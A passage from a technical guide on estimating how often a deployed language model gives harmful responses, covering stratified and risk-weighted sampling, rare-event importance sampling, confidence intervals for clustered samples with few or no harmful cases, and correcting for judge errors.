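The developer also needs to know the inclusion probabilities, which rules out most collections of hand-picked difficult cases. These are useful for finding failures, but without known probabilities the developer cannot use them to estimate how common the failures are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI took recent conversations, removed the old model's response and generated a new one with the model it was about to release. Across four GPT-5-series deployments, this method predicted rates of misbehaviour better than baselines that used adversarially selected production data.

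### A sample with two strata

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of the prompts in a large log. The developer draws 100 flagged prompts and 100 unflagged ones at random, and samples five responses to each.

| Stratum | Share of all prompts | Prompts by number of harmful responses | Harmful responses out of 500 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 98 with none, one with 1, one with 4 | 5 | 1% |
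| Flagged | 5% | 70 with none, ten with 1, five with 3, fifteen with 5 | 100 | 20% |

Pooling the labels gives 105 harmful responses out of 1,000, or 10.5%, with an iid interval of 8.6% to 12.4%. This describes an artificial mixture in which half of the prompts are flagged. The weighted rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

To find its standard error, the developer averages the five labels for each prompt and calculates the variance of those averages within each stratum. The variance is 0.0068 for routine prompts and 0.133 for flagged ones. Because the strata have known sizes and equal clusters, the ordinary stratified formula applies:

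0.95² × 0.0068/100 + 0.05² × 0.133/100 ≈ 0.000061 + 0.000003

The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.80 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 3.5%. If the developer used the strata and weights but treated the 1,000 responses as independent, the standard error would be only 0.43 points, and the resulting interval of 1.1% to 2.8% would be far too narrow.

Routine traffic accounts for about 95% of the variance, although it produced only five of the 105 harmful responses. Each routine prompt in the sample represents 19 times as many logged prompts as each flagged prompt, and the variance formula squares that factor. One routine prompt, with four harmful responses, contributes 0.76 percentage points of the 1.95% estimate.

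If the developer had happened to draw a harmless prompt in its place, the estimate would have been 1.19%, with a standard error of only 0.26 points. The interval, from 0.7% to 1.7%, would look much more precise, but only because the sample had missed a rare kind of prompt.

The example also shows that counting positive labels can understate the error. By the rule of thumb for uniform samples, 105 harmful responses should give a relative error of about 20%. Here the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 81%, because the harmful responses share prompts and most of them come from a small part of the traffic.

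### How many prompts to draw from each stratum

For a fixed number of prompts, the standard error is smallest when the number drawn from each stratum is proportional to W_h S_h, where W_h is the stratum's share of the population and S_h is the standard deviation of the prompt averages within it. This rule, called Neyman allocation, draws more prompts from strata that are large or whose prompts differ widely in how much harm they produce.

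In the example, S_h is about 0.082 for routine prompts and 0.365 for flagged ones. Multiplying by the population shares gives 0.078 and 0.018, so about 81% of the sample, or 162 of the 200 prompts, should come from routine traffic. If the example's rates and variances are the true ones, the options compare as follows.

| Design for 200 prompts | Routine prompts | Flagged prompts | Expected harmful responses | Standard error, in percentage points |
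|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 190 | About 10 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Strata in proportion to traffic | 190 | 10 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Equal strata | 100 | 100 | 105 | 0.80 |
| Neyman allocation | 162 | 38 | 46 | 0.68 |

Sampling equally from each stratum yields five times as many harmful responses as sampling in proportion to traffic, but almost the same standard error. Neyman allocation still samples flagged prompts at nearly four times their share of traffic. It does not sample them more heavily because the classifier misses about half of the harm, which the developer can measure only by labelling routine traffic. A better classifier would leave less harm in routine traffic and justify a larger flagged sample.

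The best allocation can change with the goal. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, studies a loss that multiplies errors on a rare class so that it counts as much as the common one, which makes equal allocation the right default. A harm rate has no such multiplier, but a developer who wants separate rates for flagged and routine traffic may still prefer samples of similar size.

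Neyman allocation requires the developer to know S_h before collecting the labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring classifiers in use, because estimating the variances would take many labels. The two-stratum example supports their concern. If the first sample had missed the routine prompt with four harmful responses, the developer would have estimated S_h for routine traffic at 0.02 instead of 0.082, and would have assigned only 102 of the next 200 prompts to routine traffic instead of the optimal 162.

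A minimum sample for each stratum helps keep low-risk strata from being sampled too thinly. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) sorted Reddit comments into ten strata by a classifier's score and used Neyman allocation, but labelled at least 50 comments in every stratum. For harm rates, it also makes sense to give the low-risk stratum more prompts than a small pilot would indicate, since a pilot will often find no harm there.

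Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional strata and draw the riskier items more often within each one. They compared this combination with other designs on six classification datasets, dividing the mean squared error under random sampling by the error under each design, so a ratio above 1 is an improvement. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, the combination achieved 1.65, while score-based draws without strata achieved 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 80 labels, however, score-based draws alone did better than the combination, with 3.44 compared to 2.20.

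### How many responses to take per prompt

When the number of responses is fixed and the population of prompts is large, sampling one response per prompt gives the most precise estimate, as *How Low Can You Go* (2026) notes for the pass rates of language models. With 500 prompts per stratum and one response to each, the two-stratum example would have a standard error of 0.43 points. The developer would wrongly report the same figure for 100 prompts per stratum by ignoring the clustering. Dividing the 1,000 prompts between the strata by Neyman allocation would lower the standard error further, to 0.36 points.

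Repeated responses become worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because experts have to write them. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_g the cost of generating and judging one response. With a prompts and m responses to each, the total cost is a(c_p + m·c_g), and the variance is proportional to (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/a. For a given budget, the developer therefore wants to minimise

(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) · (c_p + m·c_g)

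Multiplying this out leaves one term that grows with m, ρ·m·c_g, and one that shrinks, (1 − ρ)·c_p/m. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

m* = √[(c_p/c_g) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give this formula in terms of the two variances. If ρ is 0.8, the best number of responses per prompt is five when a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, and one when it costs as much as four. Prompts from an existing log cost almost nothing, so a developer who samples from a log should usually take one response to each.

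Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times. The estimates ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model. These values apply to code generated at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature would probably add generation noise and make repetition more useful.

The exact choice of m matters little near the optimum. On the same benchmark, five runs per problem are optimal if a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times as much as that, using five runs would widen the interval by 1.3% compared with the best choice, and if they cost a tenth as much, by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to learn how much of the variance comes from generation, for which two or three runs are enough.

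### Pinterest's daily measurements

With strata, every conversation in a score range has the same chance of selection. Pinterest instead gives each item its own probability when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It samples Pins, the images and videos that users post, rather than model outputs, but the statistical problem is very close to estimating a harm rate from a chat log.

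Pinterest wants to know what share of a day's views went to violating content. If Pin j had C_j views and Y_j is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this share is

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

The chance of drawing a Pin is proportional to

C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε)

where s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. In production both exponents are 1, so the chance is roughly proportional to views times risk. The small constant ε keeps every probability above zero, and Pins without a score typically receive the day's median. The score affects only which Pins enter the sample. A language model then labels each one according to a written policy.

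Write p_i for the probability of the i-th draw. The estimate is the ratio

θ̂ = Σ (C_i Y_i/p_i) / Σ (C_i/p_i)

Both sums vary from sample to sample, so Pinterest uses the linearised variance, treating the sample as a single stratum and each draw as its own primary sampling unit.

All views of a Pin share one label, so treating views as separate observations would create clusters with a ρ of 1. Pinterest avoids this by sampling Pins instead of views. Each sampled Pin gets one label and contributes one value to the variance, however many people saw it. A developer could similarly sample conversations with probability proportional to their length times their risk score. But responses in a conversation can have different labels, so the judge would have to label all of them or a random few, and the conversation would be the primary sampling unit.

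In production at Pinterest, risk-based sampling raised the share of violating Pins in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 Pins a day in each area and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. It keeps the actual violation rates confidential. The published factors describe the increase in positives, not the reduction in interval width, and the two-stratum example shows that these can be very different.

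Dobi and colleagues measured interval widths in a simulation with 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them violations, and a budget of 10,000 labels. Adding the risk score to the draw probabilities raised the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Without the score, the developer would need about 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision.

Relying too heavily on the score, however, can give violating Pins with low scores very large weights. When both exponents are 1, the number of views cancels out of C_i/p_i, so a draw's weight is proportional to 1/(s_i + ε). A violating Pin with a score of 0.1 then moves the estimate about ten times as much as one with a score of 1. With γ = 4, it moves the estimate about 10,000 times as much.

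Pinterest monitors this problem with Kish's effective sample size:

ESS = (Σa_i)² / Σa_i², with a_i = C_i/p_i

The effective sample size equals the number of labels divided by Kish's factor for unequal weights. In the simulation, raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15% but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of labels, and a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

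Neyman allocation helps explain why moderate exponents work best. If each item is its own stratum and has a small probability q of being a violation, its standard deviation is about √q, so the best draw probability is roughly proportional to views times √q, not views times q. If the score equaled q, the best exponent would be about 0.5. In the simulation, q rises much faster than the score, so exponents between 1 and 2 do better.

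Kish's measure can also fail to reflect a loss of precision, because it depends on the weights but not the labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score progressively worse at separating violations from other content, the estimates remained practically unbiased, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size still rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the labels. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of positives and checks whether a few heavily weighted items dominate a day's estimate. When it updates the model that supplies the scores, it compares estimates from the old and new scores, which should differ mainly in precision.

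Pinterest has also tried reusing labels from one sample for later estimates. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of a content category in each of ten score ranges, then weight each rate by that range's share of views in a new experiment. This has the form of a stratified estimate, but it is unbiased only if the rate within each range stays the same. In one experiment that filtered out high-scoring content, fresh labels showed a fall of 0.70 percentage points, while the reused rates implied a fall of 1.03 (both figures are altered for confidentiality). Old labels would be even less reliable for estimating a new chatbot's harm rate, because changing the model can change the rate within every score range.

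### Outputs too rare to sample directly

Weighting traffic by risk helps to find dangerous prompts, but some prompts produce harm only once in many thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with importance sampling. They generate responses from a modified version of the model that is more prone to harmful output, then weight each harmful response by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the modified model)

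Averaging these weights over all sampled responses, counting harmless ones as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of harm. The principle is the same as in a log sample, except that the developer changes how often responses occur instead of how often existing ones are sampled.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, and the modified model does so once in five. In 500 responses, the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones. The modified model would produce about 100, with an average weight of 1/2,000. If those weights were all equal, the relative standard error would be about 9%. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 1.25 million responses to match that.

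Real weights vary widely, so the gains are smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their reference estimates used 10,000 direct responses per prompt, which would contain only about one harmful response at that probability. They also give some far lower estimates, including one of five in a trillion, which direct sampling could not realistically confirm.

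The main danger is a kind of harm that the modified model rarely produces. In the example, suppose half of the original model's harm takes a form that the modified model produces only once in 10,000 responses. About 95% of samples of 500 would contain no such response and would give an estimate of about half the true probability. Their standard errors would not reveal the problem. In the other 5%, a single response would usually have a weight of 0.5 and add ten times the true probability to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the modified model close to the original and choosing its settings to lower the variance.

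An independent comparison was less favourable to their method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested it on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with a budget of 1,024 samples and five repetitions. Its average estimates differed from direct estimates by 31%, 44% and 129%. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples from the original model but devotes more effort to promising partial responses, differed by 14% to 26%.

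This comparison is weak evidence against importance sampling in general. The modified model gave harmful responses 0.4% to 2.3% of the time, about as rarely as the original model, so it had little of the intended advantage. The effective number of harmful responses was between one and six, too few for a reliable estimate by any method.

Liu and colleagues also show that importance samples can become misleading when the definition of harm changes. In a test with toxic stories, they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the existing samples. At the lowest cutoff, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because its modified model had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. A sample from a log is safer when the definition changes. As long as every conversation had a known chance of selection, the developer can relabel the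 sample and use the same weights, although the estimate may be less precise.

Importance sampling reduces generation noise but not the variation between prompts, so estimating a harm rate for a population of prompts still requires many randomly drawn prompts. Angell and colleagues tested whether their estimates could predict the worst-case risk on unseen queries, using 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to the evaluation set and predicted the risk on the rest quite accurately. But rewrites of the same request would have ended up in both sets, so the test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings but not whether it can predict the risk of new requests.

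## Rare harms, zero counts and few clusters

Linearised intervals are reliable only in large samples, and for a harm rate the most important measure of sample size is the number of clusters that contain a harmful response. A sample of 3,000 responses to 300 prompts may include only two or three prompts that produced a harmful response, or none.

### No harmful responses

Suppose a developer draws 300 prompts at random and takes ten responses to each, and the judge finds no harm in any of the 3,000 responses. Every linearised value is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The cluster bootstrap gives the same interval because no resample can contain a response judged harmful.

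*First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026) reports a simulation in which samples of 1,000 observations contained an average of 0.5 events, and about 60% of samples contained none. The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals each covered the true value only 39.5% of the time.

A better approach is to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced no harm. If n independent trials each have probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

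1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the modern discussion to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show the risk is zero. Kaur applies the bound to red-teaming, where finding no harm in 520 independent prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate.

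If all 3,000 responses are independent, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.1%. If the ten responses to each prompt are always all harmful or all harmless, the sample contains only 300 independent trials and the bound is about 1%.

The 1% bound is valid however strongly responses to the same prompt are correlated. It limits the share of prompts that would produce any harm in ten responses, and the harm rate per response cannot exceed that share when every prompt has the same number of responses. When conversations differ in length, a bound on the share of harmful conversations may not hold for the rate per response, because the harmful conversations may be the longest. If no conversation is more than five times the average length, the developer can multiply that bound by five to get a valid bound on the rate per response.

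A tighter bound requires an assumption about ρ, the intraclass correlation. One option is to replace n with the effective sample size, 3,000/(1 + 9ρ). Another is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the prompts' harm probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean p. The chance of no harm in m responses to one prompt is then the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ)

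The developer raises this product to the power of 300, sets the result equal to 5% and solves for p. The table also includes a simpler model in which all risky prompts have the same probability of harm and the rest have none.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound if all risky prompts are equally risky | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
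| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 0.50% | 0.34% |
| 0.8 | 366 | 0.82% | 0.79% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The developer cannot tell from a sample without harm which row applies, and so has to take ρ from earlier models or similar tests. With the planning values of 0.5 to 0.8 suggested earlier for repeated prompts, the bound is several times the 0.1% that the iid calculation gives. Even when ρ is known, the bound depends on how harm is distributed across prompts. The beta-binomial bounds are lower because that model spreads some of the harm over many mildly risky prompts, and ten responses to each of 300 prompts would probably have included some of that harm.

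### A handful of harmful prompts

The linearised interval remains unreliable when the judge finds a few harmful prompts. Suppose that a small share of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. If X of the sampled prompts are harmful, the estimated rate is proportional to X and its standard error is roughly proportional to √X. Measured in prompts, the interval is therefore about

X ± 1.96√X

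If the expected number of harmful prompts is three, a sample with one harmful prompt gives an upper limit of 2.96, just below the true value, and a sample with none gives an upper limit of zero. About 20% of samples contain one or no harmful prompts. Less than 1% of samples give an interval that is too high, so nearly all the errors make the model look safer than it is.

The table gives coverage for this all-or-nothing case when the sample contains many prompts. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval treats each prompt as one trial.

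| Expected number of harmful prompts in the sample | Chance of finding none | Coverage of linearised 95% interval | Coverage of exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 93% | 98% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 95% | 96% |

In this simple case, about 20 harmful prompts are enough for the linearised interval. A sample needs more if the harmful units have very unequal weights or lengths, because a few of them then dominate the estimate.

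With one to three harmful prompts, the lower limit falls below zero, because 1.96√X exceeds X when the number of harmful prompts, X, is between 0 and 3.84. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the general condition for n independent answers as an observed rate below 1/(1 + n/3.84). Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible values but doesn't change the coverage, because the true rate can't be negative. The upper limit, which matters more for safety, is still too low.

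The standard error is itself a poor estimate when few prompts produce harmful outputs. If a sample of 300 prompts is expected to contain three that do, the estimated variance fluctuates about as much as one with six degrees of freedom, even if the software reports 299.

### Strata in which the judge finds no harm

A stratum with many sampled clusters and no observed harms is more likely to mislead an analyst than one with a single sampled cluster, because it adds exactly zero to the estimated variance and the software gives no warning.

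In the two-stratum example of the previous section, routine prompts made up 95% of traffic, and the developer sampled 100 routine and 100 flagged prompts. Suppose the judge had found no harm in the routine sample and the same 20% harm rate in the flagged one. The estimate would be 1.0% with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, giving an interval of 0.6% to 1.4%. But if 2% of routine prompts always produced harm, the overall harm rate would be 2.9%, and a sample of 100 routine prompts would still include none of the harmful ones about 13% of the time.

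An effective sample size calculated from that standard error does not help, because it comes to about 3,000 when the judge labelled only 1,000 responses. A safer method is to calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each stratum and add the bounds, weighted by traffic. The bounds are 3.6% for routine prompts and about 27% for flagged ones, so the combined bound is 4.8%. This is cautious, since both strata are unlikely to be near their limits at once, but it reflects the limited evidence about 95% of the traffic, which comes from only 100 harmless prompts.

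*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares several methods in simulated two-stage samples, including some that switch to exact limits when a stratum contains no cases. The method with the best coverage combined separate intervals for each stratum, based on the F distribution and a rescaling factor. Methods based on the binomial variance tended to have negative errors, while F-based methods tended to have positive ones.

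### Corrections for few clusters

The simplest correction is the t multiplier described earlier, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of strata. With 300 prompts and no strata, the multiplier is 1.97, so close to the usual 1.96 that it corrects almost none of the error caused by rare harm.

The t interval also assumes that the estimate and its standard error are independent, which is true for normally distributed data. Bowyer and colleagues point out that binary scores violate this assumption. In their simulations of the difference between two models, t intervals had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution but were sometimes more than 100 percentage points wide.

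Qiu, whose cluster bootstrap had only 85% coverage with ten templates, cites a 2002 paper by Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey on reducing the bias of clustered standard errors. Their correction, now usually called CR2, addresses the fact that a large cluster pulls the estimated rate towards its own, which makes its deviation from that rate too small. For an unweighted sample without strata, the corrected variance is

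v = (1/n²) · Σ r_i²/(1 − h_i)

where r_i is the number of harmful responses in cluster i minus the number expected at the overall rate, and h_i is the cluster's share of all n responses. When all clusters are the same size, this equals the linearised variance. For the six conversations used earlier, it raises the standard error from 7.0 to 7.7 points.

Bell and McCaffrey also adjust the degrees of freedom for unequal clusters, choosing the number that makes the variance estimate about as variable as a chi-squared distribution would imply. The six conversations then have about 2.9 degrees of freedom instead of five, because two of them contain two thirds of the responses, and the multiplier rises from 2.57 to more than 3. CR2 is useful for samples with a few unequal conversations, but it cannot correct for harm that the sample missed, because the corrected variance is zero if every r_i is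 zero.

### Intervals based on an effective sample size

Survey statisticians have adapted several binomial intervals to clustered and weighted samples. They first convert the estimated variance v into an effective sample size:

n_eff = p̂(1 − p̂)/v

Suppose a developer samples ten responses to each of 40 randomly drawn prompts. Three prompts produce eight, five and three harmful responses, and the others produce none. The harm rate is 4%, the clustered standard error is 2.4 points, and the effective sample size is about 65 instead of 400.

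The logit interval is the one calculated earlier from the log odds of the six conversations. The standard error of the log odds is the standard error of the rate divided by p̂(1 − p̂), which gives 0.63 here. The method fails when the estimated rate is zero because the log odds are then infinite.

The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate P for which

(p̂ − P)² ≤ 1.96² · P(1 − P)/n_eff

The Wilson interval uses the variance that the estimate would have if P were the true rate, so its width is not zero when p̂ is zero. With an effective sample size of 300 and no harmful outputs observed, the upper limit is 1.3%. In the all-or-nothing example, with each prompt counted as one trial, the interval's coverage ranges from 91% to 97% over the cases in the coverage table.

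*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* shows that the logit and Wilson intervals become equivalent as the effective sample size grows while the true rate stays fixed. They can still differ when harm is so rare that even a large sample contains only a few cases.

The Rao–Scott adjustment, named after J.N.K. Rao and Alastair Scott, corrects a test statistic instead of a standard error. The developer calculates how much worse each candidate rate fits the data than p̂ does, using the ordinary binomial likelihood ratio statistic

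2n · [p̂ ln(p̂/P) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − P))]

The developer then divides the statistic by the estimated design effect and keeps every P for which the result is at most 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, modified the exact binomial interval for survey data. The Korn–Graubard interval takes four steps:

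1. Calculate n_eff, which is 65.4 in the example.
2. Multiply it by the square of the t quantile for n − 1 degrees of freedom divided by the t quantile for clusters minus strata, a formula that SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* also gives. With 399 and 39 degrees of freedom, this lowers the effective sample size to n* = 61.8.
3. Multiply n* by p̂ to get an effective number of harmful responses, x = 2.47.
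4. Take the 2.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n* − x + 1 as the lower limit, and the 97.5th percentile of one with parameters x + 1 and n* − x as the upper limit.

| Method | 95% interval for the 40 prompts |
|---|---|
| iid | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| Linearised, multiplier 1.96 | −0.7% to 8.7% |
| Linearised, t multiplier | −0.9% to 8.9% |
| Rao–Scott likelihood | 0.9% to 10.6% |
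| Wilson | 1.3% to 11.8% |
| Korn–Graubard | 0.7% to 12.3% |
| Logit | 1.2% to 12.6% |

The last four intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, because a sample with few harmful prompts provides stronger evidence against very low rates than against high ones. The t multiplier widens the linearised interval equally on both sides, so it moves the lower limit, which is already negative, further below zero.

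All four methods use the estimated variance, so errors in that estimate affect their intervals. R Documentation's *svyciprop*, the help page for the survey package's confidence intervals, warns that all the package's methods under-cover when the true rate is close enough to zero, and that none works when the observed rate is exactly zero. In that case, some other software substitutes the actual number of responses for the effective sample size. For the 300 harmless prompts, this would again give the bound of about 0.1% that assumes 3,000 independent responses.

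### How the intervals performed in survey simulations

In "limited simulations", Graubard and Korn found that their interval had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, the logit transformation or a Poisson approximation. They applied it to survey estimates of HIV prevalence and cocaine use, which also involve few positive cases.

*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) is a much larger comparison, of eight intervals on 648 combinations of design and population, with 10,000 samples for each. Each sample contained 30 to 280 people, drawn from four strata in clusters of one to seven. True rates averaged 5%, 10% or 30%, and ρ was at most 0.25.

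They calculated most intervals twice, once with the true effective sample size and once with an estimate from the sample. The ordinary interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, performed badly both times. The alternatives rarely had serious problems with the true effective sample size, but most often under-covered with the estimated one. This suggests that estimating the variance is the main remaining difficulty and matters more than the choice among the better intervals.

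Franco and colleagues therefore tried to stabilise the variance estimate by assuming one ρ for all strata and calculating the design effect from it. They compared this with an adjustment by Natalie Dean and Marcello Pagano, which resembles Korn and Graubard's but puts 1.96 in the numerator. Both methods widened the intervals by about 7% on average. With clusters of seven, the pooled-ρ method had coverage of 94% to 97.5% in settings where the Dean–Pagano adjustment had coverage of 94% to 96%.

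Under-coverage was worst with clusters of seven and a ρ of 0.25. Even the exact binomial interval, calculated with the pooled ρ, had coverage that was too low there, by at most 1.5 percentage points. It was also among the widest intervals. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For the 40 prompts, the Bayesian interval would run from 1.4% to 11.8%, almost the same as Wilson's.

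The methods may perform worse on harm rates than these results suggest. Franco and colleagues left out samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their coverage figures do not reflect the zero-count problem. Repeated responses to harmful prompts probably have a ρ well above 0.25, and many harm rates are far below 5%. The pooled method also became less conservative as the data came closer to these conditions. With clusters of seven, a rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.25, it overestimated the effective sample size by 33% on average.

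### Small evaluations and Bayesian models

Bowyer and colleagues studied the same problem in evaluations of language models. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They computed intervals using the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution in large samples. With 100 independent questions, these nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was even lower in smaller tests, and the bootstrap also performed poorly. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals did well.

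The 92.5% coverage is an average over all possible success rates, most of which are far from 0 and 1. For a rare harm, coverage depends on the expected number of harmful clusters and can be much lower, even with thousands of responses.

In their clustered experiment, only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave correct coverage at every sample size. The ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave incorrect coverage in small samples. The Bayesian model gives each cluster its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d, so the number of successes in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. The intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(1 + d). The prior for θ is uniform and the prior for d is exponential with mean 1, so ρ has a prior median of about 0.59, which happens to be reasonable for repeated harm prompts.

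The experiment somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the researchers generated the data from the same distributions that the model uses as priors. The model's coverage stayed close to the correct level when they used three other distributions of success rates. They say they know of no readily available frequentist method for this kind of clustered data, but survey statisticians had been adapting Wilson and exact binomial intervals to clustered samples since the 1990s. The researchers tested only the versions that assume independent questions, so the experiment does not show that the hierarchical model is better than the Korn–Graubard interval or the Wilson interval with an effective sample size.

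The hierarchical model still gives an upper bound on the harm rate when the judge finds no harm. For the 300 harmless prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%. Most of the information about ρ comes from the prior, so a developer who expects responses to the same prompt to be less correlated could reduce this upper bound by choosing a different prior.

The published code also needs adapting for rare harms. It draws 10,000 values of θ from the uniform prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. Only about 60 would fall below 0.6%, which is too few for a stable result. Using more draws, or concentrating them near zero, would solve this.

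Priors can distort the estimate more if the developer sets them separately for each prompt. Longjohn and colleagues use independent beta distributions for a fixed set of prompts and leave the choice of priors open. With a uniform prior for each prompt, ten harmless responses to a prompt give a posterior mean harm probability of 1/12. Across 300 such prompts, the estimated harm rate would be 8.3%, with an interval of roughly 7.5% to 9.2%, even though the judge found no harm. Together, the 300 priors act like 300 additional harmful responses. A hierarchical model avoids this by using all the prompts together to estimate how rare harm is.

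### The dispute over exact intervals

Kaur objects to using an effective sample size in the exact binomial interval, as the Korn–Graubard method does. The exact interval's guarantee applies to a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is usually fractional and is calculated from an approximate variance. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the actual counts and an interval that adjusts for clustering with a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations (a regression method for correlated data).

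Noonan similarly warns that an estimated effective sample size does not automatically give a valid guarantee, and derives a bound for a different problem that allows any dependence within clusters. The same inequality, applied to the 300 harmless prompts, gives an upper limit of about 7%. Treating each prompt as one trial also allows any such dependence and gives a tighter limit of 1%.

Fractional counts are the weaker part of the objection, because the beta distribution accepts any positive parameters. The approximation is also safer than it may seem when ρ is known and harm is rare. Let X be the number of harmful responses among m responses to one prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

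P(X > 0) ≥ E(X)²/E(X²) ≈ mp/deff

where deff is the design effect. The chance of finding no harm in the whole sample is therefore at most about e^(−n_eff·p), which is what the effective sample size calculation assumes. The resulting upper bound can be too high but not noticeably too low. This is why it is at least as high as the other bounds in every row of the zero-count table.

The stronger objection is that the developer has to estimate the design effect. With two or three harmful prompts the estimate is very unstable, and with none it is undefined. But the alternatives do not fully avoid this problem. Generalised estimating equations typically use the same kind of clustered standard error and also fail at a count of zero. A beta-binomial model needs a prior or an outside estimate of ρ when few outputs are harmful, and its basic form does not handle sampling weights or strata.

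For a weighted sample from a log with at least several harmful conversations in each important stratum, the Korn–Graubard or Wilson interval seems more practical, although neither has an exact coverage guarantee. For repeated responses to equally weighted prompts, a hierarchical model uses the data better, provided the developer reports how the result changes with the prior for ρ. If the judge labels no responses harmful, the exact bound that counts each prompt as one trial requires neither a prior nor an estimated design effect.

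## Errors made by the judge

The intervals described so far assume that every label is correct. They account for differences between samples of responses, but a judge that makes mistakes will make them in any sample. The interval therefore estimates how often the judge flags a response, which can be far from how often a response is harmful.

Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful. A judge flags 90% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The measured rate is then

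0.90 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 99.9% ≈ 0.59%

The judge labels 99.5% of responses correctly, yet the measured rate is almost six times the true one, and about 85% of the flagged responses are harmless. A larger sample does not correct this error. With a million independent responses, the 95% interval would run from 0.57% to 0.60%, still well above the true rate. If the developer halved the true harm rate, the measured rate would fall only to 0.54%.

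### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Write P for the true harm rate, q for the measured rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The calculation above is q = sP + f(1 − P), and solving it for P gives

P̂ = (q̂ − f̂)/(ŝ − f̂)

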